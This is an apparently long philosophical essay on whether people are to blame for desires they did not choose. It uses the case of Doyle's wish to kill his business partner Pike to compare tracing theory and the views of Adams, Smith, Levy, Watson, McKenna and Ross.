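Other suppression experiments have used white bears and word pairs, which are less gripping than a wish to kill. But *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023) trained people to suppress their own fears and found that the more intense fears lost more of their vividness. After three months, the suppressed fears were no longer less vivid than fears they had not practised suppressing, but there was no sign of a rebound.

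On this evidence, Doyle has a fair chance of keeping Pike's death out of his mind for an evening. The large effect in Wang and colleagues' analysis probably overstates his chances, because they compared suppression with concentrating on the thought, which is closer to Doyle's weeks of dwelling than to an ordinary evening. His chances are also worse if he is exhausted and worrying about how to pay his bricklayers. Even if he succeeds in suppressing the thought, he may still want Pike dead, just as he does when he is thinking about bricks.

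### How common murderous thoughts are

Doyle's experience is not unusual. In a study published in 1993, Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked undergraduates to describe the last time they had thought about killing someone. At least one such fantasy was reported by 68 per cent of the students, and by 69 per cent in a follow-up. Crabb later asked students a similar question in *The material culture of homicidal fantasies* and found that most of the fantasies began when someone frustrated or threatened the student. Most also involved weapons such as guns, knives and clubs rather than bare hands.

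David Buss, an evolutionary psychologist, ran the largest study of homicidal fantasies. The Dayton Daily News, reprinting a piece from *The American Scholar*, reports his main finding, that 91 per cent of men and 84 per cent of women had had at least one vivid fantasy of this kind. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes* (2005), he studied 5,000 people, including 375 murderers, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Men and women differed more in what set off the fantasies than in whether they had them. Among men who had thought of murdering their partners, 54 per cent had the thought because the woman ended the relationship.

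Some of these people may have fantasized about a killing without wanting it, and the surveys relied on their memories. Still, the results make it hard to believe that only people who have spent years indulging their hatreds ever want to kill. They also show a limit to external control, because the usual triggers are things that other people do. No reasonable precaution would have let Doyle avoid his trigger, since he was only checking the firm's accounts.

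### Blame traced to an earlier choice

According to volitionists' tracing theory of blame, Doyle is to blame for his wish only if he could have foreseen that his earlier choices would lead to it.

Aristotle gives an early argument for tracing blame to earlier choices in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.5). He argues that people become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by drinking, because doing something repeatedly forms the corresponding character. He thinks only a completely senseless person could fail to know this, so someone who keeps cheating becomes unjust voluntarily. But that person cannot stop being unjust just by wishing to. Aristotle compares him to a man who fell ill after ignoring his doctors. The man could once have stayed healthy, but he cannot now recover at will, just as someone who has thrown a stone cannot get it back.

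Aristotle also considers the objection that everyone pursues what seems good to him and nobody controls how things seem. He replies that if a person is somehow responsible for his character, he is also somehow responsible for how things seem to him. By this reasoning, if Pike's death looks attractive to Doyle because he made himself vengeful, he could not excuse himself by saying that it just looked attractive.

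Edward Sankowski applied this kind of view to emotions in "Responsibility of Persons for Their Emotions" (1977). Adams calls the paper attractive but rejects its theory. Justin Oakley took a similar view in *Morality and the Emotions* (1992), emphasising how people can cultivate their emotional dispositions over time.

To see how the theory works, suppose that Doyle has nursed grudges since his twenties. When a supplier cheated him, he spent his evenings going over the injury and imagining the man ruined, and he enjoyed it. His wife told him that he was teaching himself to hate people, but he took no notice. Twenty years later, he opens the accounts and wants to kill Pike. On the tracing theory, he is to blame for the wish if all of the following are true:

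1. Earlier, he did something, or failed to do something, that was under his direct voluntary control.
2. He was at fault for it.
3. It led to the wish he has now.
4. He could reasonably have been expected to foresee that it might lead to a desire of this kind.

Doyle could have gone out with his wife instead of brooding, and he ought to have listened to her. If his brooding made him the sort of man who reacts to a theft by wanting to kill the thief, and her warning was clear enough, he is to blame for the wish. But if he has always let grudges go, and the shock of losing everything produced the wish, it can't be traced to an earlier choice. He is then not to blame for it, even if he wants to kill the thief just as strongly.

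The theory is more plausible when the earlier choice is recent. In the version where Doyle dwells on Pike's death for weeks, he may notice after a few days that he hates Pike more each time he rereads the bank statements. If he keeps rereading them, he can see that he is making his hatred worse. He may not be to blame for having the wish on the first night, but he is at least partly to blame for still having it in the third week. The evidence about calming down and suppressing thoughts supports this, because it suggests that people have more influence over how long a feeling lasts than over whether it comes.

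### The ungrateful beneficiary

Adams's main counterexample to the tracing theory concerns a person who has just realised that he is ungrateful. A woman has done a great deal for him, perhaps making great sacrifices. He has made light of her help in his own mind and even resents it, because he hates being dependent on anyone. His ingratitude seems blameworthy, so according to the theory an earlier choice should explain why.

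Each attempt to trace his ingratitude to a voluntary fault leads back to another involuntary one. He may have treated her badly, which may have made him less grateful still, but he did so because he was already ungrateful. He also failed to struggle against his ingratitude, but he did not know about it, and nobody is to blame for failing to treat their house for termites when they have no reason to suspect any. Perhaps he should have known. According to Adams, though, he failed to notice because he cared more about thinking well of himself than about the truth, and he did not choose those priorities either.

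A defender of tracing can look further for an earlier choice that would explain the blame. Alan Donagan, whom Adams discusses, held that ignorance is culpable only if it comes from negligence, a failure to take due care. Perhaps the woman once looked hurt, and the man wondered for a moment whether he had been unfair to her and then turned on the television. That would be a voluntary omission, and if there were many such moments, tracing may explain much of the blame. But Adams's example does not require any such moment. If we would blame the man before finding out whether there was one, our blame does not depend on it.

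A defender of the tracing theory can also deny that the man is to blame. If no choice of his led to the ingratitude, we can call it ugly and think less of him without blaming him for it. This position is consistent, so the example does not refute the theory. But it does show that anyone who holds the theory has to give up some blame that most people would find natural.

Adams raises a further difficulty, that an attitude may be much more blameworthy than the earlier choice that led to it. He imagines someone who imprudently fails to leave a bad situation in time and ends up embittered, cynical about morality and full of racist resentment. If the person had come through unharmed, we might not have blamed him at all for staying. Adams concludes that when we blame him for his resentment, we are not mainly blaming him for his earlier imprudence.

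This difficulty combines with the one about ingratitude. If Doyle was already spiteful when he first began to brood, his bad state of mind came before any of the choices that are supposed to explain it. If he was only an ordinary young man with hurt feelings, his brooding was a small fault, and it is hard to see how it could account for serious blame now.

The usual reply is that a small fault can have serious results, and that people are to blame for the results they risked. A driver who has one drink too many and kills a cyclist is to blame for the death, even though many people have drunk as much and got home safely. This example supports blaming people for results they knew they risked. Drivers know that drinking can kill people, but few people who sulk after an argument know that they might come to want to murder someone as a result.

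Defenders of tracing could instead say that Doyle is to blame for more things than a luckier brooder whose partner never robbed him, but is not a worse or more blameworthy person. That seems fair to both men, but it means that the wish itself adds nothing to how much blame Doyle deserves, and Adams would say that we blame him chiefly for the wish. Schmidt (2020), in *The Problem of Mental Responsibility*, suggests that "responsible" has two senses. In the first, people are responsible for their attitudes only through what they could have done about them, while in the second they are responsible for them directly. If he is right, tracing is a good account of the first sort of responsibility but cannot explain the second.

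### What a person could have foreseen

Manuel Vargas raises a different problem in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005). In his best-known example, Jeff is a middle manager who lays people off rudely and without considering their feelings. He acts this way because he is a jerk, which he became on purpose. At fifteen, he noticed that boys who acted like jerks were popular with girls, and he set out to become like them. The behaviour is now second nature. Jeff seems to be to blame for how he treats his employees, but a fifteen-year-old could hardly have foreseen that his plan would lead him to lay people off cruelly decades later.

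John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in "The Triumph of Tracing" (2009) that it was enough that Jeff could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, which even a fifteen-year-old can understand. He did not need to foresee these particular redundancies.

That seems right about Jeff, since being a jerk mostly means treating people badly. Doyle's case is harder because, when he was brooding about the supplier, he could have foreseen becoming a bitter man, but probably not that he would one day want to kill his closest friend. If we describe the result more loosely, it is easier to say that he could have foreseen it, but the description is then less like the wish we are blaming him for.

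Aristotle thought that everybody knows how character forms. People do know that repeated cheating makes them dishonest, but they know much less about how to manage their feelings. Kjærvik and Bushman found no support for the popular beliefs that venting or going for a run is a good way to get rid of anger. Psychologists still disagree about whether pushing a thought away helps. A man who spent years hitting a punchbag to work off his rage may have sincerely and reasonably believed it would make him calmer. If he was wrong, he was mistaken about psychology, and it would be harsh to blame him for the rage he still has.

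### Attention as something people do

If blame for an emotion has to rest on something voluntary, it might be better to look for something voluntary in the emotion itself than in choices made long ago. Monteleone (2013), in *Feeling in Character*, argues that emotions involve voluntary acts of attention. These acts come from habit, and they reveal a person's character by showing the stable, deeply held desires that Monteleone calls concerns.

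Monteleone's opening example is a shopkeeper who becomes agitated when members of a racial minority come in. He mutters that he hates such people, follows them around the shop and finds an excuse to send them out, such as the way they wear their hats. Monteleone thinks the man's hatred is an ethical failure apart from what he says and does. This is easier to understand if attention is part of the hatred. Hating the customers would then include watching them for something to object to, and the shopkeeper could look at something else.

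The view doesn't require finding a teenage decision, and it fits the weeks when Doyle keeps going back to the picture of Pike dead. It is less helpful about the first few minutes, because Doyle was attending to the accounts as part of his job and the wish came before he had turned his attention to anything else. Adams's man who gets angry whenever he thinks about his work is in a similar position, because he has to think about it to earn a living.

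Monteleone allows that some habits of attention may be left over from childhood or even infancy, when nobody could have chosen them. A person may also attend to something out of habit without meaning to, and then his attention is not voluntary in Adams's sense. Monteleone can still assess such a person, because he thinks the habit shows what the person cares about. But that assessment rests mostly on the person's character, which brings the view close to attributionism. The two views differ more clearly when people notice what they are attending to and could stop. For example, Doyle could not help thinking of Pike when he first saw the figures, but he could choose not to take the ledger out again after dinner.

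## The case for blaming people for desires they do not control

Adams thinks it is odd to look for an earlier choice at all. If someone correctly tells me that I am incapable of gratitude, she has already accused me of a moral fault, and neither of us needs to find out how I became this way.

### Faults behind good behaviour

Adams's most persuasive example of an unchosen fault is a self-righteous person who behaves almost impeccably. Suppose two brothers share the care of their elderly mother. The elder borrows her money and forgets to visit. The younger never misses a visit and never raises his voice, but he wants above all to be the better son. He believes he would like his brother to improve, though he would hate to lose his lead. Adams thinks two such people may wrong each other about equally, although only one of them does much that is wrong.

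The younger brother's fault must lie in his motive rather than in acting on it. Visiting his mother is his duty, and nobody thinks he should have stayed at home. He cannot fix the problem by behaving differently, because he will be openly superior if he makes no effort to seem humble and insincere if he does. His contempt may show only in his face, without his knowing. He did not choose the motive and probably could not drop it by deciding to.

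The man who is unjustly furious but says nothing is a simpler case. His anger still damages his relationship with the other person, and it stops him from thinking fairly about her when he may need to. Adams blames him for these effects, although they come from his anger and not from anything he does. Both examples count heavily against the view that only conduct can be at fault, but less against Blum, who could agree that both men have moral faults and deny only that we should blame them.

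In a harder example, Donagan compared an officer trained at West Point with one raised from childhood in the Hitler Youth. Donagan thought that if neither understands that he has duties to civilians, the West Point graduate is certainly culpable, but the other man might not be, because his ignorance may come from a bad education rather than negligence. Adams disagrees because he thinks the Hitler Youth graduate's beliefs are part of who he is morally, however he came by them. Adams holds that if the man is also a victim of his education, he has a special claim to mercy but is still to blame.

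### Reproach without punishment

This sounds harsh partly because people associate blame with punishment. Adams opposes punishing people for their attitudes, though he admits he is not sure why attitudes should be exempt. He points out that punishment requires authority, such as a court or university has, while reproach does not, so children may reproach their parents. People often reproach each other for things nobody chose, as when a woman tells her husband how much it hurts that he feels nothing about what she is going through. Since reproach is a form of blame, Adams concludes that blame can be appropriate where punishment is not.

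Even when a person deserves reproach, it may be wrong to reproach him. His fault may be none of our business, or he may already be reproaching himself and struggling to change, in which case continuing to reproach him would be vindictive. Adams uses this point against the philosopher H. H. Price, who feared that blaming people for how they direct their thoughts would lead to an orgy of indignation. Adams thinks the remedy is to be more merciful about all faults. Blaming only shoplifters and car thieves, while excusing contemptuous but law-abiding citizens, would favour the self-righteous.

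### Knowing enough about what one wants

If people can be to blame for states they did not choose, something has to explain why nobody is to blame for having pneumonia. Adams tentatively suggests that we are directly responsible for a state when it meets three conditions:

1. It is a state of mind.
2. It is directed at something, as anger is directed at a person.
3. The person is responding, consciously or not, to information that is rich enough for a fairly adequate ethical appreciation of that thing, including its place in relationships between people.

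Pneumonia fails the first condition. Simple hunger fails the third because it is a primitive response to a physical stimulus. Many of young children's feelings also fail the third, because the children have not yet experienced enough. Doyle's wish passes easily, since he has known Pike for twelve years and has all the information anyone could need to appreciate what killing him would mean. The Hitler Youth graduate passes too, even if he has never met a member of the group he despises, because he knows that they are human beings. Adams is more lenient about some social attitudes. He thinks a person who has never been able to imagine a workable alternative to an unjust economic system may not be to blame for failing to see its injustice.

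A person who passes the test is responsible for a desire but not necessarily blameworthy for it, since the desire may be as innocent as wanting to go to the beach.

The third condition does not account for someone who is unable to appreciate what matters, even with information rich enough for most people to do so. Adams allows that hypnosis or insanity might excuse a person by keeping him from being himself, but he does not work out how much of this ability a person needs to be blameworthy.

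### Desires that reflect judgements

T. M. Scanlon offers a different account of why people are responsible for some states and not others. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he describes *judgement-sensitive attitudes*, which an ideally rational person has if and only if she judges that there is sufficient reason for them. Beliefs, intentions and many desires are of this kind, but height is not, because it does not depend on a person's judgements about reasons.

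Angela Smith (2006), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, builds what she calls the rational relations view on this idea. Applied to Doyle, it goes as follows:

1. Doyle's wish reflects a judgement about reasons. He need not have put it into words, but he is treating the theft as a reason for Pike to die, or treating Pike's life as worth very little beside the money.
2. Because the wish reflects a judgement, it makes sense to ask him to justify it.
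3. If it makes sense to ask him this, he is responsible for the wish.
4. If the judgement also violates a moral standard that we can expect reasonable people to accept, he is to blame.

None of these steps involves choice. Smith argues that people constantly ask each other to justify things they did not choose, as when somebody asks a friend why he is so angry about a minor slight. She also cites E. M. Forster's *Howards End*, in which Margaret has forgiven her husband, Henry Wilcox, for having a mistress, but he drives her sister from the house for taking a lover. Margaret calls him stupid, hypocritical and cruel because he cannot see the connection. She is blaming him for a failure of judgement, and it would be strange to reply that he did not choose to miss the connection.

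Susan Wolf objected that views of this kind can only grade people, as a mechanic grades a tyre as defective. Smith replies by contrasting moral criticism with a school hearing test that she once failed. The result mortified her, but she did not have to defend it. But if someone calls her selfish, they are challenging her, and she must either defend herself or admit the fault.

R. Jay Wallace argued that criticism of opinions lacks the sting of moral blame. He contrasted criticising a philosopher's views about causation with blaming him for supporting racist hiring. Smith points out that Wallace compared a harmless opinion with a harmful act. If the philosopher believed that black people are inferior, our criticism of that belief would sting just as much. This seems right, and it suggests that the sting depends on what the person thinks or does, not on whether he chose it.

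### Control without choice

Some philosophers accept that blame requires control but deny that all control works through choice. Pamela Hieronymi argues in "Controlling Attitudes" (2006) that a person who believes something has settled for herself the question of whether it is true, and that she changes her belief by changing her answer. Hieronymi calls this *evaluative control* and contrasts it with the indirect control people have through steps such as meditation.

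Conor McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, argues that people have similar control over their intentions. Suppose a millionaire offers you a large reward just for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. However much you want the reward, you cannot form the intention if you see no reason to drink the toxin. So we cannot control our intentions at will in the way we control our bodily movements. Yet a man who intends to betray his friend is to blame for intending it, even if he never gets the chance, so blame does not require the kind of control we have over our movements.

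McHugh thinks we can blame a person only if he is able to respond to reasons. He must be able to recognise reasons, which someone with paranoid delusions cannot do. He must also be able to react to the reasons he recognises. Someone with an irresistible compulsion may know that he has no reason to wash his hands for the hundredth time that day, but wash them anyway.

If this is a kind of control, people do control some of their desires, and the puzzle about blame has a new solution. If Doyle's solicitor rang to say that the bank had made the transfers by mistake and Pike never knew about them, Doyle's wish would probably disappear without his doing anything to get rid of it. But McHugh is writing mainly about belief and intention, and desires follow judgement less reliably. A smoker can be sure that there is no reason to have another cigarette and still crave one. The solution covers only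 those desires that follow a person's judgement.

### Bad without being blameworthy

Neil Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, defends volitionism against Scanlon and Smith. He agrees that people's attitudes reveal what they value and that we may find an attitude contemptible, but he denies that this makes the person blameworthy. By "blameworthy" he means that resentment and similar responses towards the person are justified.

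Levy answers each of the main arguments on the other side. He thinks that when we ask a man to justify a racist attitude, we are looking to the future. Pointing out the attitude and the reasons against it may bring it under his control and so make him responsible for it from then on. It does not follow that he was responsible all along.

Levy is also unpersuaded by the idea that attitudes are "in principle" under the control of reason. Cars are controllable in principle, but a driver whose steering wheel has come off cannot control one. He imagines discovering that most other intelligent species in the galaxy can change their height by judging that they should. Height would then be the kind of thing that usually responds to judgement, but short humans who cannot change theirs would be no more to blame for being short.

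Levy's most vivid cases involve brain damage. Phineas Gage was a sober, hardworking railway foreman until an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull, after which he became dissolute and antisocial. As Levy reads Scanlon, Gage became responsible for his new character once the change was permanent, provided he did not reject it. Levy thinks Gage was disagreeable but not blameworthy.

He then supposes that a wicked neuroscientist changes a man's character for the worse by removing some brain tissue, which she keeps in her fridge. On Scanlon's view, the man is not to blame for his attitudes in the meantime if she soon puts the tissue back, because the change was temporary, but he is to blame for them if the fridge breaks down and the change becomes permanent. But whether he is to blame for his attitudes at one time surely does not depend on whether a fridge breaks down later.

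The argument works well against the rule that only permanent changes count. Someone who shares Scanlon's general approach could drop that rule and ask only whether the man's attitudes reflect his judgements at the time. But she would then have to blame him the morning after the operation, which is hardly better.

Smith replies to Levy that the distinction between bad and blameworthy applies in some cases, but seldom to adults. We can call a dog vicious without blaming it, because its wish to bite does not reflect a judgement that we are worthless. When we call a man cruel, we criticise his judgement of how much other people's suffering matters. If we say that this judgement is bad but that he is not responsible for it, Smith thinks we are treating him as someone to manage rather than someone to reason with.

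Smith applies this to Robert Harris, an American murderer who had suffered horrific abuse as a child. After shooting two young men, he reportedly suggested that it would be amusing to dress up as police officers and break the news to the victims' parents. Smith argues that Harris may have had little responsibility for becoming cruel, but was fully responsible for the judgements he made once he was. She allows that he might be open to less serious criticism because his childhood made it harder for him to see why other people's lives matter.

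In *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History*, Daniel Miller points out a weakness in this reply. Levy can agree that Harris was answerable for his judgements, meaning that it made sense to ask him to defend them. Levy denies only that this is enough for blame. A prison chaplain might argue with Harris for years, taking everything he says seriously, and never resent him. Smith is right that it would be insulting to treat Harris like a dog, but we can avoid that without blaming him.

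Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) tries to accommodate both sides. He describes a professor who claimed not to believe in moral responsibility but called it a shoddy thing to do when someone stole his books. Watson thinks the professor need not have contradicted himself, because there are two kinds of responsibility. In one, *attributability*, the theft shows what the thief stands for, and we may judge him by it. In the other, *accountability*, we may also treat him badly for it, which is fair only if he had a reasonable opportunity to avoid stealing. On this view, even if Doyle could not have avoided his wish, it may reflect badly on him, but it would be unfair to make him suffer for it.

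Smith doubts that this position is stable. If "shoddy" only grades the thief, it is as superficial as a hearing test, and if it condemns him, it is already blame. She thinks Watson has confused whether someone is to blame with what we may do about it. A woman who spreads malicious rumours about a friend is clearly to blame, although nobody has the right to impose an official penalty on her. This is a good objection if the bad treatment is a penalty. It is less convincing if the bad treatment is resentment, which can be painful to receive. Watson could reasonably say that we owe people a fair chance to avoid it.

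### Values that someone else put there

Manipulation is a problem for a view that ignores how people came by their attitudes, though Smith can handle simple cases. A hypnotist might make a man think "Jones is evil" whenever the telephone rings, although Jones is his best friend and the thought baffles him. On Smith's view, the man is not to blame, because the thought does not reflect his own assessment of Jones.

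Miller gives a case that is harder to dismiss. Jason is a kind young man who has devoted his life to charity. One night, neuroscientists break into his room, remove the values that make him kind, and replace them with a coherent set built around the belief that the world would be better without weak people. He keeps his memories. In the morning he is surprised that he no longer cares about the poor, and supposes he has finally seen the truth about them. For the next year, nothing he could experience or think would persuade him otherwise.

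Jason's hostility reflects his judgements, fits with the rest of his outlook and would change if he found a good enough reason, so on Miller's reading of Smith he is to blame for it. Miller thinks he plainly is not, at least on the first morning. Miller can also suppose that the new values settle in and stay fixed for fifteen years. Even then, it is hard to see why the passing of time should make Jason guilty of hostility he could never have reasoned his way out of.

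Harry Frankfurt accepted that people like Jason are responsible. He argued that everyone's character comes from causes beyond their control, and that it does not matter whether another person designed it. A defender of this position can add that the neuroscientists terribly wronged Jason, and that he is responsible for having his new values but not for acquiring them.

Miller prefers to add a condition about the value's history. He suggests that a person is not to blame for a value if she acquired it in a way that completely bypassed her ability to reason and has been unable to shed it since. This does not make blame depend on her having chosen the value, so someone who rejects volitionism can accept it. The condition would excuse Jason but probably not the Hitler Youth graduate, whose teachers engaged his reasoning, however badly. It would not excuse Doyle either, because he came to want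 Pike dead by reading and understanding the accounts.

Michael McKenna (2007), in *Putting the lie on the control condition for moral responsibility*, looks at what a person can do now rather than at earlier choices. He had long been a volitionist, but came to think that requiring an earlier choice sets the standard too high for creatures who cannot foresee what they will become. He imagines a version of Henry Wilcox whose blindness comes from extreme psychological abuse in childhood. McKenna argues that this Henry is responsible if he can still assess his outlook rationally when someone points out what is wrong with it, but not if the abuse left him unable to do so. The story leaves out which of these is true.

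As a compromise, McKenna holds people directly responsible for attitudes within their *rational control*. The attitude must be open to the person's own rational assessment, and she must be able to decide freely to examine her moral outlook, even if she never does. This view keeps some of the control that Levy requires and the direct blame for attitudes that Smith defends. It also gives a sensible answer about Gage, who is excused if and only if the iron bar destroyed the relevant abilities. Its answer about Jason is less clear, because he can examine his values as often as he likes but will endorse them every time.

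On this view, Doyle is to blame for his desire even in the first few minutes, as long as he was able to ask himself whether a theft is any reason to want a man dead. That may be too strict, since a person in shock can have this ability but no realistic chance to use it. The view is more plausible about his desire the following morning.

### Judging the desire and blaming the act

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold in *In Praise of Desire* (2014) that a person's moral character depends on her intrinsic desires. She has good will if she wants what is right or good for its own sake, and ill will if she wants what is wrong or bad for its own sake. Someone with ill will, or with too little good will, is to that extent vicious. They reserve blame for wrong acts, and think a person deserves it to the extent that her act manifests ill will or a lack of good will.

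For Arpaly and Schroeder, therefore, if Doyle wants Pike's death for its own sake, the desire makes him a worse man as soon as he has it, but there is nothing to blame him for until he acts on it. Levy's view is similar but rests on different reasons. Arpaly and Schroeder do not require a person to have chosen or controlled the desire that makes his act blameworthy. If Doyle shot Pike out of hatred, the fact that he could not help hating Pike would not excuse him.

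The division explains why people are more comfortable calling a wish nasty than calling its owner guilty. The main problem for it is the case of the younger brother. On this division, he is vicious but not to blame, because he does nothing wrong, yet his elder brother surely has some grounds for resenting him. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the elder brother is only recognising a vice, but people who discover that a relative has despised them for years usually feel wronged.

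Schmidt's distinction between direct and indirect responsibility suggests why both sides seem to have a point. He proposes that different norms apply to each. Direct responsibility concerns how well an attitude fits the reasons its object provides, such as what Pike did and what his life is worth. Indirect responsibility concerns what a person should do about his own mind, such as putting the ledger away or seeing a counsellor. Someone can meet one set of norms and violate the other. A man who makes no effort to control his temper may happen to be angry only when he should be, while another may do everything he can and still be full of spite.

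### A desire its owner rejects

The views differ most over a desire that its owner rejects and cannot shift. Suppose that three years have passed. Pike has been to prison and has paid back what he could. Doyle has thought about it carefully and is convinced that the theft was never a reason for Pike to die. He has seen a counsellor, and he avoids Pike's street. But whenever he hears Pike's name, he still wants him dead. Applied to this wish, the views have different implications:

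| View | Is Doyle to blame for the wish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes, but others should be merciful | He knows exactly who Pike is and is still against him |
| Levy | No, unless he was at fault for acquiring it | He cannot control it now |
| Watson | No | He has not made Pike's death one of his ends, and he has no fair chance to avoid the wish |
| McKenna | Probably not | He can examine his outlook, but the wish does not respond |
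| Arpaly and Schroeder | No, though it is a mark against his character | He wants something bad for its own sake but has not acted on it |
| Schmidt | Perhaps directly, but not indirectly | The wish goes against the reasons he has, but he has done what he should about it |

Smith's view is the hardest to apply. David Shoemaker raised this kind of problem for it in 2011 with the example of a serial killer's mother, who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Shoemaker thinks it is pointless to ask her to justify caring, because she has no justification to offer and no argument will change her. Yet her care shows something deep about her. He concludes that an attitude can belong to a person, and be a proper basis for judging her, even if she is not answerable for it.

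Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies that the mother probably does see reasons for caring. She would be unlikely to feel the same if she had given her son up at birth and never met him again, which suggests she is responding to their history together. Smith argues more generally that people can hold a judgement they would sincerely deny. A man may believe in racial equality and still treat a stranger's race as a reason not to trust her. But Smith does not hold people responsible for genuine phobias, and she thinks obsessive-compulsive disorder counts against Shoemaker's view, because the disorder explains much of what a sufferer wants and does, but few people would hold her responsible for it.

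For Smith, whether Doyle can be blamed for his wish depends on whether it reflects a judgement he has not entirely given up or works more like a phobia. She admits that she cannot prove that all such attitudes rest on judgements, but there may still be evidence in a particular case. If the wish is stronger when Doyle remembers the boat Pike bought with the money, and weaker when he hears that Pike is ill, part of him probably still treats the theft as a reason for it. If hearing Pike's name sets the wish off in the same way every time, whatever else Doyle has heard, it looks more like a reflex.

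In *Answerability without Answers* (2013), Graham Hubbs defends Smith in another way, arguing that a person can be answerable for something without having an answer. A petty thief, asked why he stole, may say that he just felt like it. He has not justified the theft, but he has accepted that the question was fair, and he can disown what he did by admitting it was wrong. Hubbs thinks the killer's mother can do the same by admitting her care is unjustified, even if she goes on caring.

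Doyle could sensibly say this about his wish, but a man with a headache could not say it about the headache, because headaches are neither justified nor unjustified. Still, Doyle is only partly like the thief. We blame the thief because he stole when he could have refrained, and his admission comes too late to change that. Doyle has already given the only answer anybody could want from him, and he can do nothing more about the wish. McHugh takes the more lenient view of beliefs that people sincerely disown but cannot lose. He compares them to irresistible compulsions, and thinks that people may have to take steps against them but are not responsible for them in the ordinary way.

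The case is a problem for the view that people are to blame for their desires because those desires express what they think. If Doyle really thinks that Pike's life matters, the wish no longer expresses his opinion, so this view gives no reason to blame him. Adams still has a reason, because Doyle is still against Pike in his heart. Adams would not want Doyle to think of the wish as something that merely happens to him, like a toothache, because people who think of their desires that way find it easier not to change. That is good advice for someone who is still making excuses, but Doyle has less need of it because he has stopped making them.

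Doyle may still owe Pike an apology. If they met by accident and Pike saw the hatred in his face, Adams would say that Pike had a right to reproach him, however hard Doyle was trying. Levy could agree that Doyle should apologise, but he distinguishes an apology that confesses a wrong from one that only makes clear the act was not meant, as when a man treads on someone's foot in a crowded train. Doyle's apology would have to do some of both, because in a way he did mean the hatred, though he wishes he didn't.

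## Whether an unexpressed desire can break a duty or wrong someone

Pike could reproach Doyle because he saw the hatred in Doyle's face. Suppose instead that the two men never meet again, that Doyle tells nobody he wants Pike dead, and that Pike dies at ninety believing Doyle forgave him. People who still think Doyle did something wrong could mean that he broke a duty not to want Pike dead. They could also mean that he wronged Pike, by breaking a duty he owed to Pike in particular. Pike would then have had grounds for complaint, though he never knew it.

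Someone can believe that there are duties about what to want without believing that Doyle wronged Pike. A monk may think that he owes it to God not to hate anyone, and that his secret hatred of the abbot wrongs God but not the abbot. The reverse is harder to believe, because if there are no duties about what to want, Doyle cannot have wronged Pike just by wanting something.

### Ross's argument that duties are only duties to act

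The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that every duty is a duty to do something. Ross (1939), in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, considers a man who pays a debt only to avoid a lawsuit, and another who pays in the hope that his creditor will lose the money in reckless speculation. Ross thinks that both men have done their duty, which was to pay, but that their actions lack moral worth. He can therefore strongly condemn a man's motive without claiming that the man had a duty to have a better one.

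His main argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. To act from a motive, a person must think that an act would have a certain character, such as helping a friend, and must want to do an act of that character.
2. Nobody can produce an opinion or a desire on the spot by choosing to.
3. A person's duty is her duty here and now, so it includes only what she can choose here and now.
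4. So nobody has a duty to have a motive, or to act from one.

Ross accepts that people can cultivate their motives over time, and he counts doing so among their most important duties. A man who pays his debts and tells the truth all his life for purely selfish reasons has neglected this duty. But Ross thinks people improve their character mainly by carrying out their other duties, and less by anxiously inspecting themselves. On his view, Doyle has no duty to be free of his wish tonight, though he may well have a duty to put the ledger away.

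A second argument concerns the sense of duty, which Ross considers the best motive. If we had a duty to act from any motive, it would surely be this one. But a woman who pays a debt from a sense of duty thinks, "It is my duty to pay." If her duty were to pay from a sense of duty, that thought would be mistaken, because paying would be only part of her duty. She could correct it to "It is my duty to pay from the sense that it is my duty to pay", but its last clause repeats the mistake, as would the last clause of every further correction. This argument applies only to a supposed duty to act from the sense of duty. A duty not to want Pike dead involves no such regress, so only the argument from control counts against it.

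That argument depends on how we understand "can". In *The Right and the Morally Good*, Crisp discusses Philip Stratton-Lake's objection to an earlier version of the argument, which Ross published in 1930. If people have no obligation to do the impossible, a man could apparently escape a promise by making himself unable to keep it. Crisp replies that we can still criticise the man for what he did earlier, since he ought to have kept the promise and could have done so. Ross could likewise say that someone who has nursed a hatred until he cannot get rid of it has no duty to stop hating now, but ought not to have let the hatred grow.

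The third step is more doubtful. People have duties that they cannot carry out at once, such as a duty to repay a loan by the end of the year. Doyle might have a duty to stop wanting Pike dead by the end of the year, if a few months of effort would be enough. Ross would say that Doyle has only a series of duties to make the effort. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument, because it does not follow from the fact that Doyle cannot drop the desire tonight.

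### Duties to want and not to want

Adams thinks that Ross's kind of view leaves out part of what morality demands. He writes that the ethics of motives is "not merely a department of the ethics of actions". He thinks that we ought to have good motives as well as try to have them, and that it matters what a person is for or against even if she has little power to do anything about it. Many philosophers instead assume that every ethical principle must guide action, so when they ask what states of mind we ought to have, they take the question to be which ones we ought to try to develop.

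To show that trying is not enough, Adams imagines a man who works hard to get rid of his offensive attitudes, but only because he is curious whether he can. Adams would give him no credit for his efforts and would criticise him for being frivolous about his own character. Ross, however, held that the duty to cultivate good motives is just a duty to cultivate them, whatever one's reason. On this view, the curious man has done his duty, though in a morally worthless way.

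Adams and Ross both think badly of the curious man, so they disagree partly about what to call his failing. But the answer also affects what people can claim from one another, since they can claim what they are owed. If Doyle owes it to Pike not to want him dead, Pike has a claim on what Doyle wants, which he would not have if Doyle merely lacked moral worth.

In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Choice*, Portmore (2014) reverses Ross's order and argues that duties to act derive from duties to have attitudes. By "attitudes" he means states of mind that respond to reasons, much like Scanlon's judgement-sensitive attitudes.

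Portmore accepts that "ought" implies "can", but he denies that "can" always means voluntary control. Kicking a football is an action because the kicker's intention causes his foot to rise, unlike the reflex when a doctor taps his knee. Voluntary control is part of what makes something an action, so every duty to act requires it. It does not follow that duties to have attitudes require it too, and Portmore thinks rational control is enough for them. A person has rational control over an attitude if she is generally able to respond to the relevant reasons, and whether she has the attitude depends on whether she responds to them properly.

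He adds that "can" could not always mean voluntary control. An unconscious patient would raise her arms if she intended to, but she cannot raise them because she cannot form the intention. Being able to act therefore requires being able to intend. If being able to intend also required voluntary control, a person would have to be able to intend to intend, and so on without end.

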